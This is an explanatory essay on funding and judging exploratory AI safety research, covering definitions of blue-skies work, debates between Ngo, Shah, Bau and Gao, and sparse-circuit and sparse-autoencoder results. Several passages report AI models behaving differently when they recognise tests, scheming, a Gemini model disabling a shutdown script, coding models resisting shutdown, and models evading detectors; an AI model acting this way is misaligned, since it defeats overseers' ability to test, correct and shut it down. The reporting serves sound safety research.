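# Blue-skies research in AI safety: how to fund, protect and judge exploratory work

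## What blue-skies research means in AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. The part that deals with unintended goals is called alignment. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), do a good deal of this work. University groups, non-profits such as Redwood Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do it. The field is young. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of its research directions, has almost no entries before 2012 and dates the first technical directions to 2015–2017, though its counts depend on which events it includes.

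Labs pay for their own research. Most of the philanthropic money for everyone else comes from a few donors. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy, and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than all the other listed funders combined. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2026 total at $1 billion. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and some of the money is counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, of $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Governments also fund research. The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million from public, philanthropic and industry backers and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million.

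OpenAI put $7.5 million into that fund. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the grant, says the field needs independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organisation's plans. Those three adjectives mean different things, and a good part of the argument over what to fund comes from people using them interchangeably, as they often do.

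### Where the phrase comes from

The usual story, retold by Linden (2008) in *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK*, credits the term "blue-skies research" to Julius Comroe, an American physiologist. In a 1976 essay, Comroe recalled that Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, who had little sympathy for basic research, had said he didn't care what makes the grass green. Comroe remarked that Wilson might just as well have said he didn't care what makes the sky blue, and went on to describe John Tyndall, a British physicist who did care. In 1869 Tyndall let certain vapours into a glass tube, where fine particles formed, and shone a strong beam of light through the tube in a dark room. A sky-blue cloud appeared. This work led to a test for air free of floating particles, evidence for Pasteur's claim that life does not arise spontaneously, and an account of how the airways clean the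 air we breathe in. Tyndall also showed that light can follow a curved path, which led much later to the flexible bronchoscope.

Newspapers used the phrase before Comroe did. Word Histories' *‘blue-sky talk’* (2021) lists uses going back to 1947, when an Oregon columnist used it as a joke. In 1956 another Charles E. Wilson, a former president of General Electric, told a Florida audience that he had once tried to get the company to put its "blue skies" laboratories in their state, because pure research does well at a distance from factories.

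By Linden's account, Comroe asked US cardiologists which advances they valued most, traced where these came from, and found that more than 70% of the clinical tools arose from research with no cardiological outcome in mind. Advocates of basic research took the figure to Congress, but it is weaker evidence for their case than they wanted. Research that wasn't aimed at cardiology may still have had some other practical aim. Linden's own history of the heart ultrasound scan, for example, includes wartime work on detecting submarines. The figure is also based only on successes, so it leaves out all the curiosity-driven work that led nowhere.

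### Basic and applied research

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook statisticians use to measure research, gives the standard definitions that governments need to count what they spend. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but primarily for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The manual warns against treating the three as a sequence, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product.

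In *What is Basic Research?*, Schauz (2014) traces the term through German and American science policy and concludes that basic research was never a clearly separable kind of research. Scientists adopted the term in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the public had begun to expect useful results from them and they knew they could not predict which results would come, or when. It let them promise that research would be useful in general without promising any particular result. The term did not grow out of the older ideal of pure science, and it took on that ideal's sense of knowledge for its own sake only after 1945, in the United States.

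### Three questions that people run together

An older version of the Frascati definition, which Linden quotes, has a second sentence stating that scientists who do basic research may set their own agenda and largely organise their own work. Who picks the question is separate from whether anyone has a use in view, which is the subject of the first sentence. Most talk of blue-skies research also assumes that the work may go on for a long time with nothing to show. Each of these three features can vary without the others.

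Funders can limit which questions researchers choose. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company suggested directions, such as training a model to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them, and described the list as deliberately incomplete. Applicants therefore choose the question, but the company has chosen the subject (models whose weights anyone can download) and the tool. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, which presumably gives its staff a large say in which questions get funded.

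How long the work can run depends on the funder's wealth as well as its patience. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what happens if the leading labs lose, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the big safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. Donors with much of their wealth in AI are therefore less able to guarantee researchers ten years of freedom.

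In blue-skies research, people choose questions out of curiosity or to understand something, without promising a use or a result in advance. In directed research, someone sets the problem and the measure of success before the work starts. An exploratory project is a single piece of work in which researchers decide what to do next based on what they find. It can be part of a blue-skies or a directed programme.

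### Research that aims at understanding and use together

Blue-skies work and useful work can seem like opposite ends of a line. The political scientist Donald Stokes traced that picture to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research and in 1945 wrote the report that shaped US science funding for decades. According to Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model*, Bush claimed that basic research is done without thought of practical ends but still sets the pace of technological progress. On this view, a government should fund basic research without interfering in it.

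Stokes's counterexample is Louis Pasteur, who wanted a fundamental understanding of disease and fermentation but also wanted to stop milk and wine from spoiling and to deal with anthrax in sheep. Pasteur belongs at both ends of the line from basic to applied research, because placing him in the middle would imply that he was half-hearted about both aims. Stokes therefore folded the line at its midpoint into a right angle, making two axes. One measures how far a quest for fundamental understanding drives the work, and the other measures how far considerations of use do.

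That gives four boxes. Niels Bohr sought understanding, with no immediate use in mind, when he looked for a model of the atom. Thomas Edison was interested in use and had no patience for theory. He once noticed an odd effect when he heated a filament in a vacuum, but he only wrote it in his notebook and went back to electric lighting. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had thought about the effect. Pasteur belongs in the box with both motives, as does Irving Langmuir, who worked out the physics of surfaces inside General Electric's electronic components. That work won Langmuir a Nobel Prize and gave the company valuable patents. Stokes declined to name the box with neither motive, but insisted that it is not empty.

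An essay on the forum LessWrong, named after Stokes's book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, accepts his examples but disputes the category. On this view, a project aims at either discovery or invention at any one moment, and the best laboratories stand out by how fast they switch. Pasteur's fermentation work, for example, began as a job for French wine, beer and vinegar makers and led to the discovery that some microbes live without oxygen. A commenter replied that one should classify each step separately, and that it matters most whether researchers have a use in mind when they ask for money. That seems right for funding, because a funder has to decide before any switching has happened, and motive is one of the few things an applicant can describe at that stage.

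### Can research with a safety mission be blue-skies?

In the strictest sense, AI safety research cannot be blue-skies research, because it aims at a social benefit. The OECD divides basic research into pure research, which people carry out to advance knowledge without seeking economic or social benefits, and oriented research, which they expect to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Its example of oriented research is work on energy-saving technologies with no specific use in view. Studying how neural networks learn, in the belief that this will help with dangers nobody can yet describe well, is also oriented research.

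Research can be blue-skies even when a safety mission limits its subject, as long as the researcher promises no particular use or result within that subject. The term has long been used this way. Word Histories found an early example from 1958, when an engineer asked the US government to spend around a million dollars a year on "blue sky research" into turning sea water into fresh water. He wanted absolutely new ideas for a known problem.

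This definition may be too broad. Researchers could claim a safety direction for almost any work on minds, mathematics or machines, and Schauz's history gives some reason for suspicion, since "basic research" first became popular as a way to promise usefulness without specifying it. One practical check is whether a researcher could drop the original question for a better one, and finish with no application, without breaking the agreement with the funder. If so, the work is blue-skies. The funder may still ask why the area matters for safety.

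### Four examples

Agent foundations uses mathematics and conceptual analysis to study what goals, beliefs and decisions are in any reasoning system, human or artificial. Singular learning theory describes mathematically how learning systems generalise from their training data, and the research group Timaeus applies it to alignment. A researcher might instead study an open question about an existing model, such as "what is the Assistant persona?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot presents to its users. Or a lab might ask a team to build, by a certain date, a detector that catches 95% of a set of deceptive answers.

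| Work | Is a use known in advance? | Who chooses the question? | How long without a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Only a direction | Mostly the researchers | Often years |
| Singular learning theory | A broad aim, no promised tool | The research group, within its programme | Years for the theory, less for single experiments |
| "What is the Assistant persona?" | No | The researcher | Days or weeks to a first observation |
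| Detector with a fixed target | Yes | The lab or funder | Until the deadline |

The persona question is as blue-skies as anything in the table, and it involves no theorems and no long wait. Theoretical work can be directed. A funder may ask for a proof that a specific training method has a specific property, and will know at the end whether the proof exists. Long-term work can be directed too. Making fresh water from the sea at a price farmers could afford was about as definite a goal as one could set in 1958, and engineers told Congress that they had no present prospect of reaching it. Directed work can also include exploration. The detector team could spend its first month looking around inside the model with no fixed method, as long as it comes back with a detector.

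### Odds that nobody knows

Blue-skies research is hard to fund partly because funders usually have no sound basis for putting odds on its success. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this kind of situation uncertainty, and distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of a major success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the funder can tolerate many individual failures. Now suppose the funder does not know whether the chance per grant is 5% or 0.01%. If it is 0.01%, the chance that all 100 fail is about 99%, so the funder cannot tell whether 100 grants are enough to make a major success likely.

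Funders learn only slowly from experience which estimate is right. Twenty failures in a row have a 36% probability if the true chance of success is 5%, and 99.8% if it is 0.01%. A funder who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely would, after those twenty failures, still give the 5% estimate about a one-in-four chance. If the funder averages the two estimates, as a Bayesian would, the decision depends on how far the funder trusts the most optimistic estimate, which is often the applicant's. At the start the average is about 2.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% estimate.

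Even this example wrongly assumes that the funder knows what a success would look like. The OECD observes that nobody can say precisely at the outset of a project what kind of outcome it will have or what it will cost. In 1869, nobody could have estimated the odds that Tyndall's work would lead to the bronchoscope, because nobody had thought of a bronchoscope.

People in AI safety disagree in this way about bets the field has already made. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives push safety researchers away from ambitious problems, and thanked those who had taken on such problems without success. He considered listing them but was uncomfortable deciding whom to include without a more thorough analysis. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he would rather hear which directions had been good bets at the time, and named the work of the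 Alignment Research Center, a theory group, as one. He thought mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internals, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what the people doing it could have done instead.

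## The case for leaving researchers free to follow curiosity

Abraham Flexner, an American educator, made the classic case for curiosity in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), written while he was running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had only added the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, Heinrich Hertz had detected them, and neither had a use in mind. Flexner believed that most of the great discoveries that benefited people came from curiosity, and that administrators should leave such researchers alone. When a Harvard professor who had won a stipend at the Institute asked what his duties were, Flexner told him he had no duties, only opportunities.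 He admitted that this freedom would extend to some harmless cranks and waste some money, but thought the benefits of bacteriology alone far outweighed everything wasted in developing it. He also refused to rest his case on usefulness, because he held that new knowledge needs no further justification.

### Ngo's argument against theories of change

AI safety funders want a safer outcome, so few could accept that knowledge needs no further justification. People in the field usually defend researchers' freedom as the better route to useful results. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this argument in December 2025 when commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and turned to problems on which it could test its progress.

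Ngo was sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change (a stated chain of steps from the research to a safer outcome) or by whether it would produce results within ten years. He expected such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In a version of the claim that he called provocative, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Ngo also suggested that considering only plans they thought would work within ten years would have given them a sense of scarcity and tension.

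If Ngo is right, asking for a theory of change does harm in two ways. Funders who rank applications by their theories of change will tend to reject the projects whose results are hardest to foresee, which would include the most important ones. Researchers will also learn what funders ask for and stop thinking about questions they couldn't defend in an application. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum essay, describes a similar problem in interpretability. It argues that when people compare interpretability with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it produced any understanding.

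But Newton and Darwin succeeded, as did Galileo, whom a commenter on an earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, cited to make the same point. These examples show that a breakthrough can come without a theory of change, but like Comroe's figure on cardiology, they leave out the work that led nowhere.

Ngo also complained about a loss of ambition. Some older researchers, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had aimed at fundamental scientific progress on intelligence. Many later gave up, but they knew what they were giving up on. Ngo feared that the next generation would give up without ever learning that they could aim for it. He suspected that effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates to find how to do the most good, had steered his own generation away from this aim. A commenter in the same thread quoted Patrick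 Collison, the co-founder of Stripe, who found it hard to see how writing Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* would have scored well by that movement's methods.

### Persuasion, engineering and science

Ngo first described much of the field as "marginalist", but came to regret the word because it conflated two things he was sceptical of. He then distinguished three kinds of work. The first pays off mainly by changing what politicians and company leaders decide. Ngo put alarming demonstrations in this group, along with many tests of dangerous abilities and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The second, engineering-type work, tries to make models more aligned by whatever methods seem to help. Ngo wanted more of the third, science-type work, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If it succeeds, people will know that a solution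 works before they have to rely on it.

The same topic can fall under more than one heading. Stopping models from acting differently when tested could be a step in engineering safer models, but Ngo thought it could also drift into gathering better evidence to convince politicians and lab leaders. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science. He thought the DeepMind team's new approach was nominally engineering but might end up being mostly persuasion. He thought agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of AI safety that were robustly good, and he was unsure whether much of the rest, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), had done more good than harm.

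Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think they can succeed at incremental work should generally lean towards it. After Ngo clarified his terms, Shah made the same claim about engineering-type work, and added that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science. He thought several existing methods could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and AI control, which is meant to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to. Shah conceded that people might not know in advance whether these methods were enough.

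Ngo replied that he did not believe everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He wrote that engineering-type work might well reduce risk, but that this would take luck and the work could easily do harm. He also put the chance of doom below 50%, which Shah found hard to reconcile with his low opinion of engineering. Shah argued that if the outcome is uncertain and depends on many things, there should be many ways to improve the odds, and engineers should find some of them. Shah also thought that almost any part of the field, including the scientific part, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected the field's engineering work to reduce risk substantially overall.

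Shah is more convincing about engineering, because Ngo offered little evidence that engineering fails to help, beyond his own confusion about its effects. But Shah's reply does not refute Ngo's claim about breakthroughs. Most progress can be incremental even if a few of the largest advances come from people who could not have said what their work was for. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Shah, conceded that a major paradigm change might reduce risk even more, or might just waste a lot of time.

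### Bau and Galileo's telescope

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, responded to the DeepMind team in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides his laboratory's research into three kinds by aim. Adversarial research looks for gaps between what a model outputs and what it represents internally, in order to build a lie detector. Empowerment research tries to improve people's understanding, for example by teaching them things that only AI systems have learnt so far. Bau thinks this kind is the most important and that the field does too little of it. Scientific research investigates what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that people have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

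Bau defends the scientific aim with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were making spectacles, which Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the following year, built his own, and increased its magnification from threefold to twentyfold by grinding lenses from Murano glass. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no military use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

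A reader named Davi objected that the story made Galileo's curiosity look idle, when he had long been thinking about the deepest questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and edited the essay to explain that sixty years earlier Copernicus had proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. He added that he didn't mean people should spend all their days on "idle random musings". Another reader thought Galileo had been curious because he could expect definite answers to questions that people could previously only speculate about.

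The corrected story supports a more limited kind of freedom. Galileo had no practical use in mind, but he had a large question and an instrument that could help answer it. A funder could ask applicants for both without asking for a theory of change. Practical work also deserves a good deal of credit, since Galileo got his glass and the idea of the telescope from the spectacle trade. He gained knowledge of the universe, and Bau thinks people should pursue questions about thinking even without a practical reason, so a safety funder would still have to decide whether the answers are likely to make AI safer.

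### Gao's case for understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the attempt to fully understand how neural networks work, partly because behaviour can be ambiguous. A model that behaves well may be aligned, or it may be scheming, which means pretending to be aligned until it has a chance to act differently. Gao compares studying behaviour to looking for a bug by having a program print out a few values at a time. Each value is a small clue, and together they can mislead. Programmers who switch to a debugger, which lets them watch the program run, often find that they had been making wrong assumptions.

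Gao's other reason is that understanding should remain useful as models change. Future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works can better judge which changes would break it. People who fix software by changing settings until it runs can't predict when it will break again. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) supports this more formally. It argues that a method's success on a test justifies conclusions about other situations only if that success rules out explanations of how the model works that would also pass the test but fail elsewhere.

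A commenter on Gao's essay added that when developers use a detector to correct a model, they create pressure for the model to hide what the detector measures. Understanding the cause of the problem might let developers fix that cause directly, and might be harder for the model to evade.

Gao differs from Ngo in how much he wants from feedback. He calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", but also thinks a field needs good empirical feedback, because it is hard to make progress without measuring it. He suggests two kinds of measure:

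- **Feature quality.** A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to stand for a concept. Researchers write an explanation of when it is active, replace the real activity with activity simulated from the explanation, and check whether the model still performs as well.
- **Circuit faithfulness.** A circuit is a set of internal parts that together carry out a task. Researchers test whether their proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. A strict version, causal scrubbing, swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

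According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures devised so far. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and progress means doing well on increasingly strong ones. Ngo's objection doesn't apply to this kind of feedback, which shows whether people understand a model better without requiring an explanation of how that understanding will change the world. Gao offers such an explanation anyway, and his programme has a goal and some measures before the work begins, so it is more directed than anything Flexner had in mind.

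### Sparse circuits

Gao's main evidence of progress is his own team's work. In 2022, researchers found a circuit for a simple language task. It included more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, and each head had 64 channels. Gao writes that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

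Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) achieved this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models with most of their weights set to zero. Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly a network's parts affect each other, and in an ordinary, "dense" model nearly all of them are nonzero. Gao's team set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step, and gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

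The team trained its models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error at a target level while every other part was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a piece of quoted text with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

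One of the circuits also led to a correct prediction. A model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so the team expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some evidence for Gao's claim that understanding carries over to other models, though it covers only small models and one simple task.

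Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. The team has found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the ability of frontier models. It hopes instead that small sparse models will show researchers what to look for in large dense ones.

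Later work has found problems with the circuits. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then made up a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" if the sentence opened with a man's name and "when" if it opened with a woman's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the correct word more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. If the algorithm can find a circuit for a task the model never learnt, it can also give a false picture of what the model does.

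In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. He searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the circuits produced the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which fails when both people have the same gender. The original model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Drori set the removed parts of the model to zero, while Gao's team had replaced them with averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. He blames the search algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

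Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem of choosing a circuit by studying one weight at a time. They had a language model write a rule for when a weight matters, then removed the weight and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. A rule passed only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it just where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%.

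On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the Gao team's model passed reliably. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same design and trained on the same stories, 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. So sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but most of the nonzero ones still have no short explanation.

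There may also be ways to find circuits in dense models with less computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits traced through a model's ordinary neurons are as sparse as those traced through the output of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into many parts, in the hope that each has a meaning people can understand.

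### Whether full understanding is possible

The first commenter on Gao's essay thought he was asking for something impossible. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, that person has to hold more detail than fits in a human head, because models absorb much of the detail of the world. Looking up only the details relevant to one question, as Gao might suggest, wouldn't be enough to be certain of the answer. The person would also have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing the whole model.

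Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. A commenter had once been more optimistic about this, but when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, and some attention heads make the model's final answer less likely, so it is hard to tell what any part contributes. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious.

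Gao accepts that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. His team raises the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Potts (2025) is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that people designed and built neural networks, which are closed and deterministic, and that biologists aren't put off by systems that should be much harder to understand. But people designed the training procedure and did not choose what the networks learn from it, so having built them helps less than Potts suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), repeats Gao's judgement that current tools fall far short of comprehensive understanding.

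The objection is a good reason not to expect full understanding, but a weaker reason to stop the research, because partial understanding can be useful, as the long-list prediction was. The commenter liked most of the research directions that Gao defends, wanted them in the field's portfolio, and thought many of them were more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

### Curiosity and dangerous capabilities

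The most awkward objection to this view is that curiosity helped create the danger. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked Ngo whether curiosity hadn't been the main driver of AI progress until money and power took over in the last few years. The commenter would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because some safety problems are hard for decision-makers to see, and solving only the visible ones could make companies more confident about deploying a system that still has the others.

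Ngo replied that in the field's first few decades, AI researchers really were trying to understand cognition. He said the field put that aim on hold when it turned to deep learning, and especially to making models ever larger, because this improved easily measured scores. He admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the past, and suggested a test. If he is right, many researchers should have been slow to adopt deep learning because it explained so little about cognition. He suspected this was true but had not checked.

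Even if Ngo is right about the history, understanding a network can help people to build a stronger one. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warned that interpretability good enough to be useful for safety could also prove useful for capabilities. Potts gives examples of this in defending the field. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model to continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another type of language model. In August 2025, Potts could not point to a comparable success for safety. His first example of a field that people once dismissed as irrelevant is theoretical physics "until the atomic bomb", a case where the research helped to produce a weapon.

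Flexner also wrote that scientists are no more to blame for the use of explosives and poison gas in war than for an earthquake or a flood. That may be fair to the scientists, but a funder still has to consider the consequences when deciding what to pay for.

This objection still holds, and Ngo's premise strengthens it. If nobody can foresee what the most important research will lead to, nobody can foresee its harms, and a funder can't assume that freely chosen work will do more for safety than for capabilities. The objection gives funders a reason to care which subjects they leave researchers free to explore, but not a reason to prefer deadlines and targets, since directed work can also feed capabilities. Sparse models look like a fairly safe subject, since few companies would build a product that costs at least 100 times as much to run as an equally capable rival. General discoveries about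 how language models learn are riskier, because anyone training a larger model can use them.

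## The case for tying research to early tests

Ngo and Bau were arguing with people who had tried ambitious work and been disappointed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained that it gave up on complete reverse-engineering because progress had been slow, both its own and other people's, and because the newest models had started to do things that safety researchers could study directly, such as noticing when they were being tested. The team now wants each project tested on a real model, preferably within weeks.

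The team's main reason for wanting early tests is that researchers easily fool themselves. Its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, to go well. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five years. But it would want early tests even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers move faster when they get feedback on each one.

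### From a distant goal to a test

Suppose a team wants to check how well aligned future models are. Its checks would fail on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The team therefore sets a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a North Star: stop models from acting differently when tested. It can't try this on models that don't exist yet, so it then chooses a proxy task, which stands in for the goal and can be tried on today's models. Here the proxy task is to take a current model that acts differently in tests and suppress the difference.

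Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The team compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. The difference in activity is a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activity to change its behaviour. When the team subtracted this vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

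A proxy task is only worth having if success at it would be good evidence of progress towards the North Star. In this case, the vector might have represented ideas about misbehaviour as well as tests, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this, but thinks researchers have to check.

Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods first. The team had learnt this from an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that look inside a model are expensive to run on one that large, so the team began by reading Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down mattered more. When the team stated in the prompt that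 shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and the project ended there. The result may not hold for every model, because another group, Palisade, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

### Rules for exploratory projects

The team also runs exploratory projects, in which curiosity decides the next step. It thinks curiosity is a powerful source of insights but a poor guide to which of them matter, and suggests four rules:

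1. Start in a setting where findings are likely to matter for several reasons, such as the reasoning of current models or real cases of deception. Very small models don't qualify, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models.
2. Fix a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, and longer where experiments are slow. Within the time-box researchers can forget about proxy tasks, but every few days they should ask what the big idea is.
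3. At the end, look for a proxy task that could show whether the insight is real. Researchers may choose it to fit what they found, and a simple prediction about what some change will do to the model is enough.
4. If there is no such task, move on. Anyone who wants to continue should set a second time limit, and do so only once.

The test should also make sense to someone who knows nothing about interpretability. Saying that a part of the model "represents" awareness of being tested is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if changing that part makes the model blackmail people more often.

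A commenter objected to the first rule because they expected future systems to be much more aware of their situation than current ones, and possibly to scheme. For example, one way to get a secret out of a current model is to write the first words of its answer for it. A smarter model might recognize this technique, so its success on current models could be misleading. The commenter preferred to study models that researchers have deliberately trained to have the expected flaws. By the end of the exchange, the participants nearly agreed that such models suit narrow tests of one expected problem, while free exploration works better on real models.

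### What happened with sparse autoencoders

The team's belief in early tests comes largely from its work on sparse autoencoders. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and a single number usually has something to do with many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list as a sum of a few directions, chosen from tens of thousands that it has learnt. Training usually minimises

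‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the model's original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z records how strongly each direction is active. The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards using few directions, and λ sets how much that matters. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning, so researchers could only hope that the directions would have any.

If every direction had been meaningful, the tool might have given an interpretable description of anything going on inside a model. An update from Google DeepMind during this period listed the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team measured progress by how good the reconstruction was for a given number of active directions, and designed versions that scored better. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely, and nobody knew how much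 error was acceptable or what a smaller error implied about what the tool could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team published its new approach, Nanda said he didn't think he had learnt much in the first half of 2024.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then picked a task with right and wrong answers, detecting prompts in which a user wanted something harmful, and reported the results in March 2025. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on another, which contained new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests) and harmless prompts that looked harmful. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the second set because a detector that uses only a few meaningful directions is less likely to pick up accidental features of its training examples.

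The rival method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw internal activity, fitted to labelled examples. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, it ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector based on a single direction from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 directions it could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had predicted it would do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

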